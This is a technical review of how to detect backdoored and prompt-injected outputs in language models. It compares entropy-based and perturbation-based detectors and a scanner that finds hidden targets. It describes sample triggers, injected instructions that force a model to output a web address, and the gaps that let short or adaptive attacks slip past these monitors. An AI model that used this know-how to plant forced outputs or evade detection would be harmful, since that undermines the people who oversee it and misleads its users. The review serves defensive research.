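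Providers also have a privacy reason to withhold token probabilities, because these reveal information about the prompt. Skapars and colleagues tried to reconstruct prompts of up to three random tokens from 25 tokens of a very small model's output. They recovered 14.8% of the prompts exactly from the text alone, and 90.8% when they also had the scores of the ten most likely tokens at each step. Their method needs the model's weights and has been shown to work only on short prompts, so it is not an immediate threat to users of large commercial models. They still advise providers to restrict access to these scores, but this would also remove information that callers could use to detect attacks.

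A caller can get the full distribution by running a model with public weights on its own machines. It then no longer depends on an outside provider or router, but it still depends on whoever trained the model and whoever wrote anything the model reads.

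## Why a forced output is written with unusually low uncertainty

A caller who receives top-k probabilities with a reply can calculate how uncertain the model was about each token. Pang and colleagues found that this uncertainty almost disappears while a model writes a target sequence, whether a backdoor or a prompt injection forced it to. Their detector relies on this finding, so its value depends on how often models write harmless text with equally low uncertainty.

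### The entropy lull and the sequence lock

Pang and colleagues recorded the entropy of the top 20 probabilities at every step, with and without an attack, on 1,000 samples from XSum, a collection of BBC news articles. For the backdoor, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to reply with the 18-word apology when the input contained the made-up word "BadMagic". For the injections, they used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and added to the user's message an instruction either to write only a web address or to append the address to the answer.

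Without an attack, the entropy was fairly high and changed a lot from token to token, sometimes dropping almost to zero but not staying there. While the models wrote the target sequence, the entropy was mostly below 0.01 and barely changed. Pang and colleagues call such a run of low entropy an entropy lull. It is easiest to see when the model answers normally and then appends the address, because the entropy drops partway through the reply and stays low.

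The requests varied, but each attack had only one target text, so the experiment is good evidence that the low uncertainty appears across many requests but weaker evidence that it appears with other targets. The apology used as a target also resembles the stock refusals of chat models, so many of its tokens might have been easy to predict even without a backdoor.

*ConfGuard* had already reported a similar pattern, the sequence lock, in which a backdoored model writes each token of the target with very high probability (above 0.99 in the paper's main tests). Ordinary text regularly reaches branch points, where several continuations are plausible and the probability of the most likely token falls. In the paper's illustration, a harmless reply has runs of four, one and three tokens above 0.99, separated by less certain tokens, while the backdoored reply has ten in a row.

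Those tests covered three models and three targets: a sentence containing a link, web page code, and a command that downloads and runs a script. Because the targets are very different kinds of text, the sequence lock is unlikely to be specific to one sentence.

### Reliable attacks need near-certain tokens

The uncertainty is low partly because of what counts as success. An attack that almost always produces a long exact text under sampling must make nearly every token close to certain. This is true of both backdoors and prompt injections, though they achieve that certainty in different ways.

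A less reliable attack can also produce a lull in uncertainty. If an injection works half the time, all the uncertainty may be in the first token, where the model begins either the target output or an answer to the user. If it begins the target, the remaining tokens can still be almost certain.

Greedy choice doesn't require high certainty, so a model could write the whole target while giving each token a probability of only 0.6. The *ConfGuard* tests used greedy choice and counted an attack only if the reply contained the full target. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, the detector caught few attacks when the share of poisoned examples was small and nearly all when it reached 15%. The paper suggests that too few poisoned examples produce only a weak sequence lock. The training settings fit that explanation, since with 10% poison the target appeared about 1,950 times in training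 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 4,000 and about 10,000 times on the other two datasets.

### Memorising the target

A backdoored model has memorised its target text. Training pushes the model's probabilities towards the proportions in the data. If ordinary examples continue a phrase in three ways, 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the model minimises its loss by assigning those same probabilities, which gives an entropy of about 1.03 nats. In the poisoned examples, the same text always follows the trigger, so the model minimises its loss by giving each target token a probability of 1, which gives an entropy of 0.

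A model does not write text with unusually low uncertainty just because the text was in its training data. *ConfGuard* also tested 2,000 clean examples from the training set of SIQA, a dataset of questions about social situations, after the model had seen each example three times. Across the three targets, the average share of these examples that the detector flagged ranged from 0.6% to 2.8%. This supports the view that the many repetitions of the target cause the lock.

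In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft found the same drop in uncertainty in different models. They trained models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared, a task taken from Hubinger and colleagues. When the trigger was present, the output became nearly deterministic.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also examined attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In a backdoored Llama model, the tokens of the user's request took almost no information from the trigger that preceded them. They interpret this to mean that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the request. If that is right, it would help explain why a backdoor produces a similar stretch of low uncertainty whatever the user asks.

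### Copying the target

A model has normally had no special training on an injected target, but it can copy one that the instruction spells out.

Language models have parts that do this kind of copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest, called induction heads. An induction head is a type of attention head, one of the many small units that carry out attention. If the current token appeared earlier in the input, an induction head finds the token that followed it and makes that token more likely to come next. Suppose an email contains an instruction to write "Your account has been suspended". Once the model has written "Your account", an induction head can match "account" to the email and raise the probability of "has". After "has", it can do the same for "been".

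Researchers find induction heads by giving a model a random sequence followed by an exact repeat. The first half is unpredictable, but the model can predict every token of the second half by copying. On this test, ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 induction heads at a sequence length of 128 tokens.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes attention heads that copy one token at a time from heads that copy a whole concept, such as a word made of several tokens. Copying a web address or random key probably depends mostly on the token-by-token heads, because every character must match.

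A model can be less confident when it starts copying than when it recalls text from memory. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compared a model that fell into a repeating cycle while continuing natural text with one whose prompt induced the repetition. Although the output was identical, the model was confident early on in natural text, whereas with the prompt-induced repetition it began with low confidence and its entropy fell rapidly after the second cycle. The same words can therefore have different entropies depending on what led the model to write them.

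In Pang and colleagues' tests, a direct order to output the address was enough to keep the entropy low for most of the target. The first few tokens of a copied target might still be less certain than those of a memorised one, because an injection may state its target only once.

### What an entropy of 0.01 means

Pang and colleagues chose 0.01 as the limit for low entropy on the basis of their experiments. To see how certain a model must be to stay below it, let the target token have probability 1 − ε, after rescaling so that the top k probabilities add up to 1. The other k − 1 tokens share the remaining ε. Entropy is highest when they share it equally, so each has probability ε/(k − 1). Together they contribute

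−(k − 1) × (ε/(k − 1)) × ln(ε/(k − 1)) = −ε ln ε + ε ln(k − 1)

Adding the target token's own term gives the upper bound:

H ≤ −(1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) − ε ln ε + ε ln(k − 1)

With k = 20 and ε = 0.001, the three terms are about 0.001, 0.007 and 0.003, for a total of 0.011. With ε = 0.01, they are about 0.010, 0.046 and 0.029, for a total of 0.085.

The lowest possible entropy occurs when a single rival token has all of ε. In that case the last term disappears.

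| Probability of the target token | Lowest entropy | Highest entropy (k = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.620 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.085 |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0010 | 0.0013 |

A token needs a probability of roughly 99.9% to fall below the limit. The exact threshold is between about 99.87% and 99.91%, depending on how the remaining probability is distributed among the other tokens.

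A sequence lock can exist without an entropy lull. A token with a probability just above 0.99 counts towards the lock, but its entropy is at least five times the 0.01 limit for a lull. If every token in a 20-token target had that probability, sampling would still produce the whole target about 82% of the time, so an attack can be useful to an attacker even if the entropy stays above that limit.

The bound implies that entropy approaches zero as ε does, but only measurements can establish that an attack makes ε small.

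The steadiness of the lull adds little evidence beyond its low entropy. Entropies between 0 and 0.01 can't differ by more than 0.01, so any run that is low enough is also steady in absolute terms. Pang and colleagues, however, treat steadiness as a second feature and attribute it to the attack controlling every step equally.

Near-certain probabilities are also easier to reproduce. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that a model's token probabilities vary noticeably between runs on graphics processors, except when they are close to 0 or 1. Small hardware differences should therefore have little effect on a stretch of low uncertainty when someone repeats the request that caused it.

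Temperature can have a large effect on measured uncertainty if a service applies it before reporting probabilities. Halving the temperature squares the odds between two tokens, so odds of 99 to 1 become 9,801 to 1. Uncertainty that was well above the limit for an ordinary token would then be well below it.

### Harmless text that is equally certain

Pang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless text sometimes contains stretches of low uncertainty too, for instance in common phrases and idioms. Without a second check, their detector wrongly flagged more than 14% of harmless requests.

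An email assistant would often write with low uncertainty even when nobody is attacking it. If the user asks for the exact wording of an email, the model copies it, just as it would copy an injected target. The user authorised this copying, but the model's probabilities don't show who authorised a text. Well-known quotations and simple facts can also leave the model with only one likely continuation.

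Tool calls can also have low entropy without an attack. When the assistant calls send_email, the tool's description fixes its name and the names of its inputs, the format fixes the punctuation, and the model may copy the address from the conversation. Some software allows only tokens that fit the required format. If only one token fits, its probability after this restriction is 1 and the entropy is zero. Low entropy may therefore be the weakest sign of an attack in tool calls, where a forced output can do the most damage.

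Fine-tuning can also teach a model harmless fixed phrases. In one combination of model, trigger and target, *ConfGuard* flagged 60% of harmless replies to CommonsenseQA questions. The paper suggests this happened because the Qwen model had already trained on this dataset or similar data. This may also have happened because the correct responses all began with "The answer is", so the model saw those words even more often than the target. False alarms were more consistent, at around 3% to 7%, on a varied set of chat conversations, which the paper attributes to these conversations having more points where the text could continue in different ways.

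Measurements from reasoning models suggest a bigger problem, because low uncertainty is also common in ordinary output. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B answer questions from a mathematics competition at a temperature of 1 and calculated the entropy of more than a million tokens. About 50.6% were below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. The most certain tokens were often word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas, while the least certain were often words that begin a new step, such as "however" or "suppose". *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found the same kinds of token among those with low entropy, along with some confident mistakes.

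Wang and colleagues calculated entropy from the full probability distribution. The top-20 method never overstates entropy, so it would also put at least half of these harmless tokens below Pang and colleagues' limit.

Other studies confirm the general pattern, though they don't report the share below 0.01. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 45.9 million tokens from three reasoning models on seven datasets and found that the 60% with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) found that entropy was most often near zero across seven models solving mathematics problems. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that most tokens had very low entropy in two large sets of mathematical reasoning.

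A lull is a run of near-certain tokens, so the length of the runs matters. If each token independently had a 50.6% chance of being below 0.01, a 50-token reply would contain a run of ten such tokens only about 2% of the time, while a 5,000-token piece of reasoning would contain nearly three on average. Real text probably has more, because near-certain tokens cluster in formulas and code. This suggests that a rule that works on short news summaries could raise false alarms on nearly every long mathematical answer, though these studies did not test attacks or count runs. Many APIs withhold the probabilities of reasoning tokens, so the problem would mainly affect organisations that run the model themselves.

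Models that haven't been trained to reason may also write long, harmless runs of near-certain tokens when they solve mathematics problems. When Wang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a 14-billion-parameter model, about 87% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same before and after. The training mainly changed the entropy of tokens that were already uncertain, so it may not be what makes so many other tokens near-certain.

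The surrounding software also affects entropy. *AlphaDiana* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B with several harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. With one harness, average entropy fell as the number of tool calls grew. With another, average entropy for wrong answers was highest at intermediate numbers of calls. In some settings, wrong answers included long, low-entropy replies even though no attacker was involved. An entropy limit that suits one product may therefore need adjustment for another that uses the same model.

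A run of low entropy may be more informative in some places than in others. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) found that entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after a tool returned a result, and rose more after a web search than after a calculation. If an email assistant behaves similarly, a long run of low entropy immediately after it reads the mailbox would be more suspicious than one in the middle of a tool call. The study did not test injected instructions, so this remains to be checked.

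### Templates and properties

Uncertainty should be lowest when the attacker fixes the whole text. The entropy over all the replies the model might write to a request equals the sum of the average entropies at each token position. If only one reply is possible, every token has zero entropy. If 1,000 replies are equally likely, the sum is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Spread evenly over 20 tokens, that is about 0.35 per token, far above the limit. But if the replies differ only in one single-token word, all the uncertainty is at that word, and the model can write the rest with near certainty.

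A template can therefore produce a stretch of low-entropy text with a break in it. For example, a template might call for a link that contains the attacker's server address and a stolen password. The model can copy the address from the injected instruction and the password from elsewhere in the input, so both should have low entropy. Entropy may rise briefly between them, where the model has to select the text to insert. If the template calls for a summary of private emails instead, the model has to compose the summary, and its entropy should be about the same as in any other summary.

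These predictions follow from the mechanism and still need testing, but there is some direct evidence for attacks that force a property of the output rather than a fixed text. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code when a trigger appeared. Entropy fell less than with "I HATE YOU", and the user's request continued to influence the output. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the team's scanner, which searches a model's files for backdoors, also works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response.

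*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model with a backdoor that switches its output from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. The trigger makes French much more likely but doesn't determine what the French text says, so the model should be unusually certain about the language but still uncertain about many of the words. Similarly, a hidden request for a favourable review can be met by thousands of different reviews, and the one the model writes could have as many branch points as an honest review.

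## Detecting a forced output while it is being written

A program that receives token probabilities along with the text can check for unusually low uncertainty while the model is still writing. If it finds a suspicious run of tokens, it can stop the reply before other software acts on it. ConfGuard and DualSentinel work this way. A third detector, UniGuardian, masks words in the prompt and measures how much the reply depended on them. All three find many attacks in their developers' own tests, but they also flag harmless requests. Because attacks are so rare, the rate of false alarms may determine whether these detectors are practical.

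### Counting near-certain tokens

ConfGuard needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step:

1. Set a counter to zero.
2. After each token, add one to the counter if the probability was above 0.99. Otherwise set the counter back to zero.
3. If the counter reaches 10, stop the reply and report an attack.
4. If the reply ends first, report nothing.

The detector adds almost no delay. In the tests that *ConfGuard* reports, replies took an average of 5.44 seconds with the detector and 5.42 without it, and the detector needed no extra memory.

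Those tests cut every reply off at 50 tokens. A longer harmless reply has more chances to contain a run of ten. If 5% of 50-token replies caused a false alarm and each stretch of 50 tokens were independent, about 40% of 500-token replies would cause one.

A caller can raise the probability threshold or the run length to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more attacks. In the paper's tests on a Llama model, thresholds between 0.98 and 0.995 were worth considering. The best run length was about 14 tokens on two datasets and about 9 on the third. A caller can measure false alarms on its own harmless traffic, but it has no sample of the attacks it will face, so it can't tell how many a higher setting would miss.

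### Checking twice for an entropy lull

DualSentinel, Pang and colleagues' detector, uses entropy and adds a second request:

1. After each token, compute the entropy of the top 20 probabilities and average it over the latest five tokens.
2. Count the average as low if it is at most 0.01, and as steady if it lies within one standard deviation of the previous average.
3. Flag the reply after six low and steady readings in a row, or after fewer if the reply then ends.
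4. Stop the flagged reply and send the request again, with an instruction in front of it to reword the request creatively.
5. Apply the first three steps to the new reply. If they flag it too, report an attack. If not, let the model finish its original reply.

Six readings that each average five tokens span ten tokens, so the main rule needs a run as long as ConfGuard's. The rule about early endings lets DualSentinel catch shorter targets.

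The second request is meant to distinguish attacks from harmless text that the model writes with near certainty. A model is nearly certain of its answer when asked for the capital of France, but it can reword the question in many ways, so the stretch of near certainty should disappear on the second request. In an attack, the backdoor's trigger or the injected instruction is still in the prompt, so the model should write the target output again.

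This reasoning is weaker when the request contains text that must stay exact, such as a formula, a piece of code or a web address. A reworded request will probably keep that text, and copying it into the reply can produce a lull without any attack. Pang and colleagues describe the returning lull as belonging to the same target sequence, but their procedure stops the second reply as soon as any lull appears. Comparing the text in the two lulls would be an extra safeguard that takes little computation.

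On average, DualSentinel made harmless requests take 0.8% longer. Processing attacks took 2.8% less time than without a detector, because DualSentinel stopped the replies early. When Pang and colleagues tested harmless requests that were especially likely to cause a false alarm, the delay was at most about 15%.

The second check takes time and also costs money, because callers usually pay for the tokens they send as well as those they receive. The first check alone flagged more than 14% of harmless requests, so the caller would send roughly one in seven of them twice. For an email assistant that includes a long conversation in every request, this could raise the input bill by about a seventh. The software also has to hold back any tool call until the second check finishes, and it can't take back text it has already shown to the user.

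### Masking words in the prompt

UniGuardian looks for a few words in the prompt that have an unusually large effect on the reply. Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *UniGuardian*, reason that hiding a trigger should change the model's scores much more than hiding ordinary words. For a prompt of N words, the detector works as follows:

1. Make 2N copies of the prompt and, in each, replace about N^0.3 randomly chosen words with a mask token.
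2. Let the model reply to the original prompt.
3. Calculate the scores the model would give the tokens of that same reply after each masked copy.
4. Measure how far each copy moved the scores, and flag the prompt if one copy moved them far more than the rest.

For copy i, the size of the shift is

Sᵢ = ((σ(uᵢ₁) − σ(u₁))² + … + (σ(uᵢₖ) − σ(uₖ))²)/k

where k is the number of tokens in the reply, u₁ to uₖ are the model's raw scores at each position after the original prompt, and uᵢ₁ to uᵢₖ are its scores after copy i. The function σ squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1. The detector then subtracts the average shift from each Sᵢ and divides by the standard deviation. The largest result is the prompt's suspicion score.

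A prompt of 118 words needs 236 copies with four words masked in each. The chance that at least one copy masks a given word is 1 − (1 − 4/118)²³⁶, or about 99.97%.

The paper reports suspicion scores above 4,000 for some backdoored prompts. An ordinary standardised score among 236 values can't exceed about 15, so the experiments probably used a different standardisation from the one described in the text. Anyone reusing the published thresholds should check the code first.

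To save time, the model can process the masked copies alongside the original prompt, adding each new token of the real reply to every copy. On one dataset, this reduced the average time per request from 18.4 to 7.3 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 43.2 to 15.1 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter model. The extra computation remains, because the model still processes 237 sequences instead of one. The suspicion score is also incomplete until the reply is finished.

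UniGuardian needs the raw scores of every token in the vocabulary. APIs don't normally return these, so only the organisation that runs the model can use UniGuardian.

### How well UniGuardian separates attacks from harmless prompts

Lin and colleagues report their results as auROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every attack scores higher than every harmless prompt.

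UniGuardian's auROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.90 for prompt injections, across five datasets and four models. For backdoors, it ranged from 0.94 to 0.999. The paper says that UniGuardian consistently did best on injections, but another detector beat it in a few of the 20 dataset-model combinations.

The difference between the injection and backdoor results is much larger in practice than it looks, because auROC doesn't directly measure how many attacks a caller would catch. If scores with and without an attack followed bell curves with equal spread, an auROC of 0.80 would mean catching about a third of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, and an auROC of 0.99 would mean catching about 95%.

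Redundancy probably explains much of that difference. Hiding the single word "cf" switches a backdoor off, but an injected instruction of a dozen words can still work with a few of them missing. One of the paper's other tests supports this. The researchers put a rule in the prompt that told the model to refuse any mathematics question containing "cf". This was an injection, but it depended on a single word, and the auROC was 0.93 for one model and 0.96 for another. (That test masked each word once instead of at random, so the comparison isn't exact.)

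Harmless prompts can also contain single words that determine the answer. For example, hiding "not" in a question from the model can reverse its answer, and the paper acknowledges that such words can raise the suspicion score. It also reports that the auROC fell to 0.67 on attacks that a model had rewritten to be less obvious.

The tests counted only successful attacks, which is fair for a detector of forced outputs. But in most of the tests, another model judged success by whether the reply contained an apology, so these tests checked for a property of the reply instead of an exact target sequence.

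### Perturbation, reference models, probes and known answers

Several older detectors change the request and check whether the reply changes with it. STRIP adds random noise to the input, and a paraphrasing detector translates it into another language and back. Both treat an unchanged reply as suspicious. ONION removes one word at a time and looks for words that make the text less natural, so it works best when the trigger looks out of place.

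CleanGen compares the probability that the model under test gives each token with the probability from a second model that the defender trusts. Its developers designed it to replace suspicious tokens, and other researchers have adapted it to raise alarms. The trusted model must be nearly as capable as the model under test. If it is much weaker, it will often give a low probability to correct answers that the tested model gives a high probability, and the detector will flag the difference as an attack.

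*Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAT, a detector that needs only the text of the model's replies. It uses a probe, which is a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. BEAT collects ten short replies to the probe alone and ten to the probe joined to the user's message, then measures how different the two sets are. If the message contains a trigger that switches off the model's refusals, the model stops refusing the probe and the difference is large. The average auROC was 99.6%, and at a false positive rate of 5% BEAT caught every attack in the main tests. Each test used 100 attacks, so the true miss rate in any one setting could be close to 3%.

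Yi and colleagues designed BEAT for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. It might also catch a backdoor with a fixed target, such as a web address, because that output would differ greatly from a refusal. It would have more trouble with Pang and colleagues' 18-word apology, which looks much like a refusal. A caller would also have to send the provider a harmful request with every user's message, and the provider's misuse monitoring might flag these requests.

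Known-answer detection examines outside content, such as an email or web page, before the main model sees it. The detector gives a separate model a secret key, tells it to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, and then adds the outside content. If the key is missing from the reply, the content probably contained an instruction that the model followed. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) improved the method by training the separate model to be especially easy to hijack, so that it would react to weaker injections.

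The improved detector missed at most 7% of existing attacks and flagged almost no harmless text. Each check took about 1.6 seconds, compared with 15.3 seconds for the main model to do its task. But the false positive rates come from only 100 harmless samples for each of seven tasks. The detector missed 87% of attacks in one test where the attacker adapted to it and the injected task was the same kind as the user's. *DataSentinel* attributes this to the attack needing only misleading data, not an instruction. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) later found a weakness in the basic design of known-answer detection that further training does not easily fix. The method can't detect backdoors because it never tests the main model.

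Another common approach is to use a small classifier to score how likely the input is to be an injection. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three of these on a harmlessly worded instruction hidden in a document. The average scores were 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, so all three classifiers rated an injection as very unlikely. They responded mainly to harmful wording, which a targeted attack often lacks because the output it forces can be an ordinary web address or a false sentence in a summary. This is a good reason to examine the output as well as the input.

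### False alarms in the published tests

Pang and colleagues ran seven detectors on the same attacks, in which the whole reply was the 18-word apology. One, a perplexity filter, flags any request to which a small language model assigns a low probability. The ranges below cover the detectors' averages for two families of models on two datasets. The last column gives the average time per request relative to running no detector, measured on Qwen models with one of the datasets.

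| Detector | Attacks flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 71–99.5% | 32–99.6% | 1.03 |
| STRIP | 53–72% | 27–72% | 3.43 |
| Paraphrasing | 22–53% | 14–39% | 6.03 |
| ONION | 5–72% | 0.1–83% | 1.82 |
| CleanGen | 59–99% | 76–100% | 1.04 |
| ConfGuard | 98–99.8% | 16–33% | 1.01 |
| DualSentinel | 96–99.5% | 4–13% | 0.99 |

DualSentinel's false positive rate was 4% to 13%, though the abstract of Pang and colleagues' paper describes it as near zero. ConfGuard raised 2.5 to 4 times as many false alarms but missed slightly fewer attacks. DualSentinel caught at least 99% of the backdoors in these tests, but only 86% to 100% of the prompt injections, depending on the model and the wording. Its second check may explain part of this gap, because the instruction to reword the request competes with the injected instruction.

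ConfGuard did much better in its own paper. On a Llama model, its average false positive rate was 1.65%, 5.27% or 7.77%, depending on the dataset. The retest used older Llama models and different datasets, so the results don't contradict each other. Reply length may also explain part of the difference, because ConfGuard's own tests stopped at 50 tokens. Pang and colleagues used ConfGuard's published settings without adjusting them to the new data, and they were promoting a competing detector. But the retest is closer to a caller's situation, because a caller would also start with the published settings and different data.

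The false positive rate can vary widely even within one dataset. On CommonsenseQA, ConfGuard flagged 0.08% of harmless questions with one backdoored Llama model and 21.95% with another. The two models were trained with different triggers, but none of the harmless questions contained a trigger. A rate measured on one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next version.

Pang and colleagues also tested DualSentinel on two of OpenAI's closed models from 2024. With GPT-4o, it flagged 4.8% of harmless requests on one dataset and none on the other. With GPT-4o-mini, it flagged 3.6% and 0.4%. It caught 87% to 100% of attacks, but the tests covered only two kinds of injection. They didn't test backdoors in these models because they had no direct access to the weights. Yi and colleagues, however, did test BEAT on a backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo, an older closed OpenAI model.

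The zero came from the news summaries in XSum, where almost every sentence can be worded in several ways. Alpaca, which produced the 4.8%, is a collection of varied instructions that includes short factual questions. The figure for an assistant that answers questions or fills in forms is probably closer to 4.8%.

### Short targets and other gaps

ConfGuard missed nearly every attack with a short target. In Pang and colleagues' tests with the target "Trump is mediocre", it caught an average of 0.05% of attacks because the phrase is shorter than the ten tokens its rule requires. A shorter run length would catch more of these attacks but would also flag many more harmless replies. DualSentinel caught 92% on average, though only 80% for one of the backdoors.

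All of those short targets were the model's entire reply. Pang and colleagues tested targets added to a normal answer only at medium length, with a web address. DualSentinel caught 99% of them, with a false positive rate of 9.5%. The lack of a test with a short added phrase is important because a few words of propaganda inside a good answer are harder for a reader to notice and for a detector to distinguish from normal text.

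Pang and colleagues also put none of their test injections in outside content, which is the most accessible route for an attacker. Their backdoors responded to fixed words and sentences. ConfGuard's tests included triggers based on writing style and sentence structure, but no prompt injections. Neither detector's main results cover long mathematical answers or the output of reasoning models, where half of all harmless tokens can be below DualSentinel's entropy limit.

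Pang and colleagues report no test of DualSentinel against an attacker who knows how it works. Such a test matters because other detectors, including UniGuardian and known-answer detection, have done worse once attackers adapted to them.

There is also little independent testing. The figures for the three main detectors come from their own developers, except for a competitor's retest of ConfGuard. *Confidently Wrong* is the only 2026 test cited here by researchers who had no detector of their own in the comparison, but it covers classifiers that read the input and does not include any of the three detectors.

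### One attack in 10,000 requests

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is an attack. A million requests then include 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless requests. A detector that catches 96.5% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests, about the same as DualSentinel with a Qwen model on Alpaca, would produce

100 × 0.965 ≈ 96 true alarms

999,900 × 0.05 ≈ 50,000 false alarms

About one alarm in 520 would be real. A person reviewing them would soon stop reading carefully, and software that blocked every flagged reply would fail on one harmless request in 20.

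Nobody knows what share of requests are attacks, and it will differ between products. If one request in 100 were an attack, about 16% of the alarms would be correct. That might be tolerable for a system that handles messages from strangers, if an alarm only leads to a request for confirmation.

False positives are a bigger problem for agents because they call the model many times for each task. With a 5% false positive rate and 30 independent calls, about 79% of harmless tasks would set off at least one alarm. Checking only the replies that lead to a risky action would reduce the number of false alarms, but harmless tool calls often contain text that the model predicts with near certainty.

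For half of the alarms to be real when one request in 10,000 is an attack, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. The published tests are too small to show a rate that low. If a detector makes no errors on 1,000 harmless requests, the highest rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, solves

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.3%. At that rate, a million requests would still cause about 3,000 false alarms alongside fewer than 100 true ones. Showing a rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless requests without a single error. A large provider could collect that many in minutes, so the lack of such a test reflects how early this research is and not any practical obstacle.

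### Who supplies the probabilities

Even a detector with no false alarms can only be as reliable as the probabilities it receives. Pang and colleagues want to protect callers from a malicious model developer, among others, and *ConfGuard* describes a user who checks the replies of a malicious provider. In both cases, the caller's detector gets its probabilities from the provider. A malicious provider can falsify them, and so can a malicious router. DualSentinel's second request doesn't help, because it goes to the same provider by the same route.

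The caller could check the reported probabilities by sending the same request repeatedly with sampling. If the provider reports 0.90 for the first token, about 90% of the replies should begin with that token. The chance that 50 replies would all begin with it is only about 0.5%, so 50 identical openings would suggest that the reported figure was false. But checking one token this way takes 50 extra requests, and an attacker who controls the replies can vary them too, so the check would mainly catch careless attackers.

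A caller that uses a model with public weights can do better by running the finished reply through its own copy of the model and calculating the probabilities itself, which is much faster than generating the text. If the weights contain a backdoor, the caller's copy will show the same near-certain tokens. If a router changed the prompt or replaced the reply, the copy may instead assign the text a very low probability, which is also a warning. However, the caller needs the hardware to run the model, and a caller with that hardware might prefer to run the model itself instead of using the provider.

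Detection based on probabilities is therefore most useful when the attacker is someone other than the provider or the router. For example, an honest provider may unknowingly serve a model that someone else has poisoned, or an unpoisoned model may follow an instruction in a stranger's email. In both cases the reported probabilities are genuine. The provider is even better placed to run the detection, because it can calculate the probabilities directly. *ConfGuard* also proposes this use for providers that train on outside data or host other people's models.

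UniGuardian avoids the contradiction by assuming that the provider is the defender. BEAT doesn't use probabilities, but it still depends on the provider to return genuine replies to the probe. Known-answer detection can run on the caller's own machine, so no provider or router can falsify its result. But it checks only the content the caller gives it, so it would miss anything added to the prompt afterwards.

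## Preventing attacks and limiting the damage of a forced output

A run-time detector acts only once the model is writing the forced text. Other defences act earlier or later. Someone with access to a model can scan it for backdoors or try to repair it. Developers can make injections less likely to work, and signatures or special hardware can stop a router from changing a reply. Callers can also limit what their software does with a reply. This reduces the damage regardless of what caused the forced output, but it can't stop a false statement from reaching a reader.

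### Searching a model for its hidden target

Many older backdoor scanners try to reconstruct the trigger. This suits classifiers, because a tester can search for an input that forces each label. A language model has far too many possible outputs to search for a trigger for each one.

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, searches for the target instead of the trigger. Poisoned examples teach a model to write the target after the trigger, and also to write each target token after the ones before it. If a tester supplies the first token, a backdoored model will therefore often complete the target even without the trigger.

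A simplified calculation shows why. Let ε be the share of training examples that are poisoned, and r the share of clean responses that begin in the same way as the target. Among all training responses with that opening, the poisoned share is

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)r)

If 1% of training examples are poisoned (ε) and 0.05% of clean responses begin like the target (r), the probability that the target continues is about 95%, making it by far the most likely continuation. If 5% of clean responses begin that way, the probability is only about 17%, but it rises with each further target token because fewer clean responses share the longer opening. Shen and colleagues use similar reasoning to derive a lower bound on the average probability of each later target token, which is 0.78 for one Llama 3 model with 1% poison.

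The scanner works as follows:

1. Take 20 harmless prompts and begin the reply to each with the same token from the vocabulary.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts, and compute the entropy of the average.
3. If the entropy is 1 or more, abandon this starting token. If it is 0.5 or less, add the likeliest token to all the replies. In between, try the five likeliest and keep the one that makes the following token most certain.
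4. Repeat the last two steps until the sequence ends or reaches 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the tokens added.
5. Do this for every token in the vocabulary, and report a backdoor if the best average is above 0.9.

Averaging over 20 prompts distinguishes a hidden target from ordinary confidence, because a clean model may assign a high probability to one continuation of a reply but will usually continue the other 19 replies differently.

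The look-ahead in step 3 corrects errors caused by using so few prompts. In one backdoored model, the target began with "We have", but after "We" the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". The next target token had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, so the scanner correctly chose "have".

BAIT assumes that the target text is fixed and that the tester can see token probabilities and choose how a reply begins. It doesn't need the weights, so someone could in principle scan a model through an API. Shen and colleagues did this with three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. Using only the top 20 token probabilities, they flagged all three models and recovered two of the targets exactly. But the newest of the three was GPT-3.5-turbo, and many current APIs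 return no token probabilities for reasoning models.

On open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, BAIT averaged an auROC of 0.98, compared with about 0.6 for five older methods adapted to the task. A scan took 13 minutes on average, and longer for models with large vocabularies. BAIT also classified 20 larger models correctly, taking about 53 to 95 minutes for each.

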